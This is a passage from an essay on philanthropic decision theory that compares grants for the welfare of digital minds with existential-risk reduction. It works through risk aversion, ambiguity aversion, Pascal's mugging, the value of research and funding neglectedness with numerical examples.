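Clatterbuck replies that the attitude needn't be self-centred, since people object to Jane's decision even though they have no part in it. Someone might look at 1,000 possible futures and think it matters how many of them Jane improves, as well as how much better they become. But the coin example is still a problem for this defence, because option A improves twice as many futures as B and the world's prospects are still worse under A. A more modest defence is that donors usually know much more about what their money adds than about how the world would go without it, so avoiding futile projects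 may be a useful rule of thumb.

Rio and Renzo could also solve their problem by considering the difference they make together. Doing the same for digital minds grants can reverse their ranking. In the earlier example, the whole field had a 1-in-1,000 chance of influence, and each grant supplied a billionth of it. A billion such grants therefore have a 1-in-10,000 chance of helping 10^20 sentient minds. Under the squared rule, this is worth 10^12 lives, while a billion sure grants would save 2 × 10^11. The digital minds grants are worth five times as much as the sure grants when judged together, although each is worth 200 million times less than a sure grant when judged alone.

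As with rounding down, it is hard to say which group a donor should have in mind. Greaves and colleagues ask why Rio and Renzo should consider only the two of them instead of everyone, and suspect that widening the group leads back to caring about the world as a whole. Digital minds donors also differ from Rio and Renzo because their grants could all fail together. So donors who each choose to save 200 people, unlike Rio and Renzo, aren't certain to end up with a worse result.

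Spreading money over several long shots has the same limit. Clatterbuck describes Shane, who won't bet on shrimp alone but might divide his money among shrimp, honeybees and three kinds of farmed insect, each with a 0.1 chance of sentience. If the chances are independent, he has about a 41% chance of helping someone. But perhaps all invertebrates are sentient or none are, in which case his chance is still 10%. Digital minds also share a doubt like this, so a donor who wants to be fairly sure of helping someone would have to spend some of the money on something else.

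### Unknown probabilities and the case for research

Ambiguity aversion is a reluctance to bet when the evidence doesn't settle the odds. Clatterbuck's example is a bet that wins $10 if a coin lands heads and loses $5 if it lands tails. Matt has seen the coin land heads in about half of 1,000 tosses. Pat knows nothing about the coin and uses a probability of 0.5 only because it is the middle of the range. The bet has an expected value of $2.50 for both, but Pat might reasonably prefer a guaranteed $1.

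Greaves and colleagues describe a model in which a person works out the highest and lowest expected values that the evidence allows and takes a weighted average of the two. An ambiguity-averse person gives more weight to the lowest. The expected value of Pat's bet could be anything from −$5 to $10, so she should take the sure dollar if she gives the lowest value a weight above 0.6.

The foundation's answer depends on its lowest estimate. If the digital minds grant can't do harm, and its value could be anywhere from zero to ten million lives, the foundation would have to give zero a weight above 99.998% to prefer saving 200 people. If the grant might instead cost a million lives on balance, as in the earlier example of a backlash, a weight of about 91% on that estimate is enough. If it might do ten million lives' worth of harm, about 50% is enough. Ignorance about the probability of success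 therefore matters much less here than ignorance about whether the work helps or harms.

Ambiguity aversion can also be bad for groups. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors who bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, one on black and the other on red. Each can choose an urn that is half black and half red or one with an unknown mixture, where a winning bet saves slightly more lives. If both choose the same urn, one of them is certain to win, so together they save more people by choosing the unknown mixture, but ambiguity aversion can lead both to avoid it. In defence of ambiguity aversion, Clatterbuck points out that most of us wouldn't prioritise rocks on a guess that all matter might be slightly conscious, and that this may show some aversion to unknown probabilities.

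A donor can try to learn more about a bet's unknown odds instead of avoiding the bet. Clatterbuck would consider probabilities of sentience from about 0.75 to 1 for chickens and from 0.05 to 0.75 for shrimp, and thinks the uncertainty is greatest for AI. She therefore expects research on invertebrates and AI to be more useful than research on chickens.

Even donors with no aversion to risk can gain from research. In the shrimp example, if they could learn for certain whether shrimp are sentient before choosing, they would help the shrimp if so and the humans if not. The expected difference they make would be 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 40,000, or 136,000, compared with 100,000 for helping the shrimp straight away. They would also be sure that their money helped someone. For risk-averse donors who follow the squared rule, learning the answer first would raise the value of their best plan from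 40,000 to 49,600.

Learning whether digital minds are sentient would be worth little to the foundation. If it maximises expected value, it would already fund the digital minds grant. There is a 90% chance it would learn that the minds are not sentient and could save 200 people instead, so the information is worth 180 lives, compared with the ten million expected from the grant. If the foundation follows the squared rule, the information would not change its choice. Even if the minds were certainly sentient, its chance of helping them would be only 10^-12, and it would still choose to save the 200 people.

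Finding out whether the work does more good than harm could be worth far more. Suppose the grant is equally likely to gain or lose ten million lives in expectation. Its overall expected value is then zero, and the foundation should save the 200 people. If it first learned which was true, it would have a 50% chance of discovering that the grant was worth ten million lives, so the information would be worth about five million lives.

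These figures depend on research giving a definite answer, which McClelland doubts it can do for consciousness. The effects of today's advocacy on a distant future may be just as hard to discover. A donor who avoids unknown probabilities would also have to consider that nobody knows how likely the research is to succeed. Smaller questions, such as whether public campaigns for AI welfare provoke a backlash within a few years, are easier to answer, but the answers would give the foundation only part of what it needs to know.

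## Does the same objection count against reducing existential risk?

The objection also applies to work on existential risk when supporters justify that work by the size of the future. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential.) But they can often also point out that such a catastrophe could kill people who are alive today. Supporters of work on digital minds can similarly point to near-term AI systems, but less convincingly.

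### The same argument about survival

Bostrom argued in 2003 that humanity loses an enormous number of potential lives for every second it delays settling space, because the energy of the stars goes to waste. He put the loss at about 10^29 lives a second if those lives were simulated. Faster technological progress would reduce this loss, but Bostrom concluded that it matters far more whether humanity ever settles space than when, because galaxies last for billions of years and people today could bring settlement forward by decades at most. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

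In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) agreed that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important but objected that this doesn't single out existential risk, since many other actions might also affect that potential. Work on digital minds could be one of them.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, added cost estimates to the argument. They think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10^24, but they also try two lower figures. The first, 10^18, assumes a one-in-a-billion chance that humans fill the Solar System and no chance of digital minds or any larger future. The lowest, 10^14, assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and never creates digital minds. The table shows how many lives they estimate $100 would save on average.

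| Use of $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing AI risk | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

AI risk comes out best in every column, but its figures have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. The spending would then lower the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports estimates of this kind, whereas astronomers have much better data on asteroids.

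Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They tentatively reply that a whole society's chance of success isn't very small. A one-in-100,000 chance is ten times a driver's risk of dying on a 500-mile trip, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a seatbelt on such a trip. However, a $10,000 donation has only the one-in-ten-billion chance from Kosonen's example, and they doubt that people base many ordinary decisions on such a small chance. They are inclined to trust our intuitions about society and distrust those about tiny probabilities.

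Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) uses expected value reasoning about existential risk to construct another mugging. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a deadly plague. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer is also developing the only vaccine, but it needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal must buy the stranger a pint. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance and the rest of the story a one-in-a-million chance, for a combined probability of one in a quadrillion. But Earth could support ten quadrillion future lives, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early from some other cause. This reduces the figure to a tenth of a life, which is still worth the price of a pint, so he buys it.

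The stranger then warns Pascal that every choice he makes from now on will be a mugging. If he drives to one shop, he might crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. If he goes to another, its bright orange packaging might make some future leader more impulsive. Pascal would like to treat these risks as equal, but they almost certainly differ, and even the tiniest difference outweighs everything else about his shopping.

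The argument made by Balfour's mugger doesn't depend on space settlement or digital minds. It would be just as strange if Pascal chose his groceries for their effect on 10^20 digital minds. There is better evidence for organised work on pandemics than for the stranger's story, but an expected value maximiser must still take the story into account.

### Large risks and small influence

Supporters of existential-risk work often reply that the risks are far greater than one in a quadrillion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, if AI progresses rapidly until 2030. With slow progress, the median was 2%. A catastrophe on that scale would still be far short of extinction. *Announcing "Forecasting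 Existential Risks"* reports that in a 2022 tournament, the median probability given to extinction by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among forecasters with a record of accuracy.

When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk, the worried side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Even 0.12% is more than one in a thousand. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that people reason about probabilities like 10% all the time.

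However, the size of the risk doesn't show how much anyone can do about it. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) argues that your chance of making the difference is what matters. In Thornley's example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to hand it over, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

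In the same way, a 50% chance that people will mistreat digital minds doesn't tell the foundation what its grant would achieve.

Thornley thinks individuals have a reasonable chance of averting an AI catastrophe, because almost anyone can reach presidents and the heads of AI companies through about four intermediaries. People who work on digital minds can reach the same company heads, though reaching them is only the first step. One of Thornley's readers added that AI safety work could also cause a catastrophe, and that most people in the field think some respected projects are making things worse. So for both causes, we need to estimate the net influence of the work.

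### How far the comparison with voting goes

Voting is the usual example of a sensible action with a tiny chance of making a difference. In 2012 Robert Wiblin compared it with existential-risk work in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*. He put a volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and noted that nobody tells volunteers such a chance is too small to bother with. He guessed that a talented person who devoted their life to averting a global catastrophe would have a chance only ten or a hundred times lower.

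A vote can be worthwhile in a large election because the number of people affected grows as the chance of deciding the result shrinks. With n voters, the chance of casting the decisive vote is roughly k/n, where k is between 1 and 10 depending on how close the election is. Suppose there are 100 million voters, k is 2, and the better candidate would make each of 300 million residents $100 better off. Then a vote has a one-in-50-million chance of producing $30 billion in benefits, so it is worth $600 to the country on average.

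Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, proposes one in a million as a cautious threshold, above which nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging. Pilots rehearse engine failures, for example, although such a failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. He finds one in ten billion "reasonably pascalian", the same chance Greaves and MacAskill gave the $10,000 donor. But he adds that people can often combine many small chances into one above his threshold, and that even a chance below it might be worth taking.

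In a comment on Lewis's post, Chappell extends his distinction between known and invented chances to elections. Elections have known rules and past results, so a voter could trust the calculation no matter how large the electorate was.

The case for far-future work on digital minds relies on made-up probabilities, and so does the case for much work on AI risk. The comparison with voting therefore supports asteroid detection best, followed by pandemic prevention, AI safety, and finally far-future work on digital minds.

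### What people alive now have at stake

With Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, the case for funding AI safety over bednets depends on counting future generations, though with other figures it may not. On their figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, that saves 80,000 lives on average. The same money spent on bednets would save 250,000.

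The newer forecasts can reverse this result. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people, and spending $1 billion still prevents 1% of such catastrophes. That would save 800,000 lives in expectation, about three times as many as bednets would. With the 2% forecast for slow progress, the figure falls to 160,000, fewer than bednets would save. The 1% is a guess from 2021, when AI safety had much less money, and some of the people saved might not be born yet. But the conclusion now depends on ordinary quantities and doesn't require counting 10^24 lives.

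Each donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe is still small. With the 10% forecast, a $10,000 donation saves eight lives on average, compared with 2.5 if spent on bednets, but it has only a one-in-100-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Someone who ignores chances that small would buy the bednets instead.

Near-term AI systems could play a similar role in the case for work on digital minds. Mogensen and colleagues cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested in 2023 that there might be a 5–10% chance that the language models of the time were conscious, and at least a 25% chance of digital minds within a decade. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that there are a billion near-term systems, with a 0.1 credence that they are sentient, and that good treatment is worth a saved life to each. Spending $10 million on bednets would save 2,500 people. Spending it on digital minds would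 do as much good in expectation if it had a 1-in-40,000 chance of securing good treatment for all the systems. If good treatment is worth only a hundredth of a saved life to each, the required chance rises to 1 in 400.

These chances aren't Pascalian, and there are some obvious places to look for influence. Mogensen and colleagues suggest that because training AI systems takes so much computing power, how the systems are treated in training may matter most for their welfare. A few companies control most of that training. But the argument is still weaker when it rests on near-term systems than when it rests on present people. Everyone agrees that people exist, can suffer and would lose something by dying. Most of the billion systems don't exist yet, and even if they did, researchers would have few well-developed theories for telling which of their states felt good or bad.

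### Why the population multiplier cancels

Large population figures make digital minds work look far better than bednets, but not better than existential-risk work, as the user trammell pointed out in the *Discussion Thread* for the 2024 debate on AI welfare. Suppose a donor is choosing between lowering the risk that the world ends and increasing the share of future resources that goes to happy artificial minds. The size of the future typically multiplies the value of both, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

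To see why, suppose that nearly all future value is digital. Let N be the number of future digital minds, w the welfare at stake for each, and s the credence that they are sentient. For each project, let p be the probability that it makes a difference and f the share of the future's value that it shifts if it does. The expected benefits are then

survival project: p₁ × f₁ × N × w × s

digital minds project: p₂ × f₂ × N × w × s

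Dividing the second by the first leaves (p₂ × f₂)/(p₁ × f₁). The population and the credence in sentience both cancel, so the comparison is the same whether the future holds 10^20 minds or 10^58.

The two shares are connected. Give extinction a value of 0 and the best possible future a value of 1, and let x be the value of the future if humanity survives but nobody works on digital minds. A successful survival project gains x, while a successful digital minds project gains 1 − x only if humanity survives, so p₂ has to include the chance of survival.

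| Value of the future by default (x) | Gain from survival | Gain from good treatment | Chance of success at which digital minds work matches survival work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 times as high |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | equal |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | a ninth as high |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | better at any chance above zero |

Trammell's view is close to the third row. He expects a future that is very comfortable for our descendants but contains only a small proportion of the value that happy artificial minds could have added. If he is right, there is more to gain from work on digital minds than from work on survival, though he said he had almost no idea which projects would be best. In the last row, the default future is worse than extinction, so a project that only made survival more likely would do harm.

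The credence that digital minds are sentient cancels out only while they make up nearly all of the expected sentient population. If the future holds 10^14 humans and 10^20 digital minds, humans are about 1 in 100,000 of that population at a credence of 0.1. The credence would have to fall to one in a million before humans made up half.

An upper limit on value prevents the cancellation. If the value of a future with n happy beings is n/(n + K), and K is 10^12, then a future of 10^14 happy humans already has 99% of the greatest possible value. Adding 10^20 happy digital minds adds at most the remaining 1%, and a 0.1 credence in their sentience reduces that to 0.1%. Survival is then worth about 1,000 times as much as adding those minds, for the same probability of success. Work on digital minds could still be better if the minds would otherwise be miserable and there is no limit on how bad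 things can get.

Aversion to achieving nothing, by contrast, favors projects with a higher chance of success. If a donor squares the probability of making a difference, population and sentience still cancel, but the remaining ratio is (p₂² × f₂)/(p₁² × f₁). A project with ten times the chance of success and a tenth of the effect is then ten times better than the alternative, instead of equally good. For a donor who worries most about the worst outcome, the choice depends on whether that outcome is extinction or a future full of suffering.

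Some projects also change the size of the future population. A ban on creating digital minds would shrink it, whereas deflecting an asteroid would preserve it. Preventing an AI takeover might have little effect on it. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a superintelligent AI that seized power might settle other star systems with a vast workforce of other AIs, whose lives could matter morally. Preventing the takeover would then mainly change who lives and how well they live, which makes it more like work on digital minds than like preventing a pandemic.

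Both projects also depend on their effects lasting. Extinction is permanent, but averting one catastrophe leaves humanity exposed to later ones. If the risk of extinction stayed at 15% a century, civilisation would last about seven more centuries on average, and neither project would have astronomical stakes. Thorstad, in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), notes that the largest estimates assume a "time of perils", in which the risk is very high now, will soon fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and will then stay low for a million years or more. He doubts that anyone has given enough evidence for this. Chappell replied that there is a reasonably plausible case for such stability if humanity survives the next few centuries. The digital minds project depends on the same stability, and also on good treatment lasting once people have secured it.

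### How the two causes depend on each other

Digital minds account for much of the astronomical value that people claim for survival. In Greaves and MacAskill's largest scenario, in which humanity settles the Milky Way, the future contains 10^45 lives if digital life is possible and 10^36 if it isn't. Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost per second of delay falls from about 10^29 to 10^13 if people must be biological. Someone who dismisses digital minds as science fiction therefore can't use the larger figures to argue for survival.

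Even if digital minds never exist, people can still argue for reducing existential risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, 10^14 future lives on Earth are enough for AI safety work to do more good than distributing bednets. Work on digital minds, however, would have nobody to help.

Counting digital minds creates a different problem for supporters of human survival, who usually assume that future lives will be good on average. Suppose that 10^20 digital minds will exist and that we have a 0.1 credence that they will be sentient. Suppose also that, if sentient, they have a 60% chance of all being miserable and a 40% chance of all being equally happy. The expected total is then as bad as 2 × 10^18 happy lives are good, which far outweighs the good of 10^14 happy human lives. On those numbers, survival is bad in expectation unless someone improves the minds' prospects. A donor who cares about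 survival because of the far future therefore has a strong reason to care how digital minds will fare.

Work on digital minds also depends on survival. One participant in the *Discussion Thread* argued that if AI safety fails, a hostile AI will ignore anything written about AI welfare, and that if it succeeds, there probably won't be many suffering AIs. The first point seems right for most writing on the subject. The second is doubtful, because an AI that reliably obeyed its owners might treat other AIs only as well as its owners told it to.

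### Differences in evidence, goals and funding

With the multiplier gone, the choice between the causes depends on each one's chance of influence and the share of value it could shift. For some existential risks, people can measure progress. By 2012, NASA had spent $71 million on a survey that tracked more than 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Estimates of AI risk are much less certain, and those of the worried and sceptical groups differed by a factor of about 170. The invented estimates discussed earlier, of the digital minds field's chance of making a lasting difference, differed by a factor of a million.

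The meaning of success is also clearer for existential risk. People who disagree about whether future lives count can still agree that a plague that kills billions would be terrible. There is no similar agreement about digital minds, so a campaigner could win a moratorium on creating them and still not know whether it had helped.

Timing also seems to favour work on existential risk. A participant in the debate thread argued that people will understand AIs much better later and can correct most mistakes about their welfare then, whereas extinction would remove every later opportunity. Another replied that finding and training experts might take six years, and that people who are present when a discussion starts can influence it. This reply gives a reason to train a few people now, even if most of the work on digital minds can wait.

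The clearest advantage of digital minds work is that it has so little funding. Greaves and MacAskill say that neglectedness is crucial to their argument, and they aren't sure the argument would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the long term. If each doubling of a field's budget adds a fixed amount to its chance of success, an extra dollar does less good the more money the field already has. Suppose AI safety has $300 million a year and digital minds work has $3 million. The next dollar then does as much good in digital minds as in AI safety even if doubling the digital minds budget achieves only a hundredth as much as doubling the AI safety budget. If the digital minds budget grew to $50 million, doubling it would have to achieve about a sixth as much.
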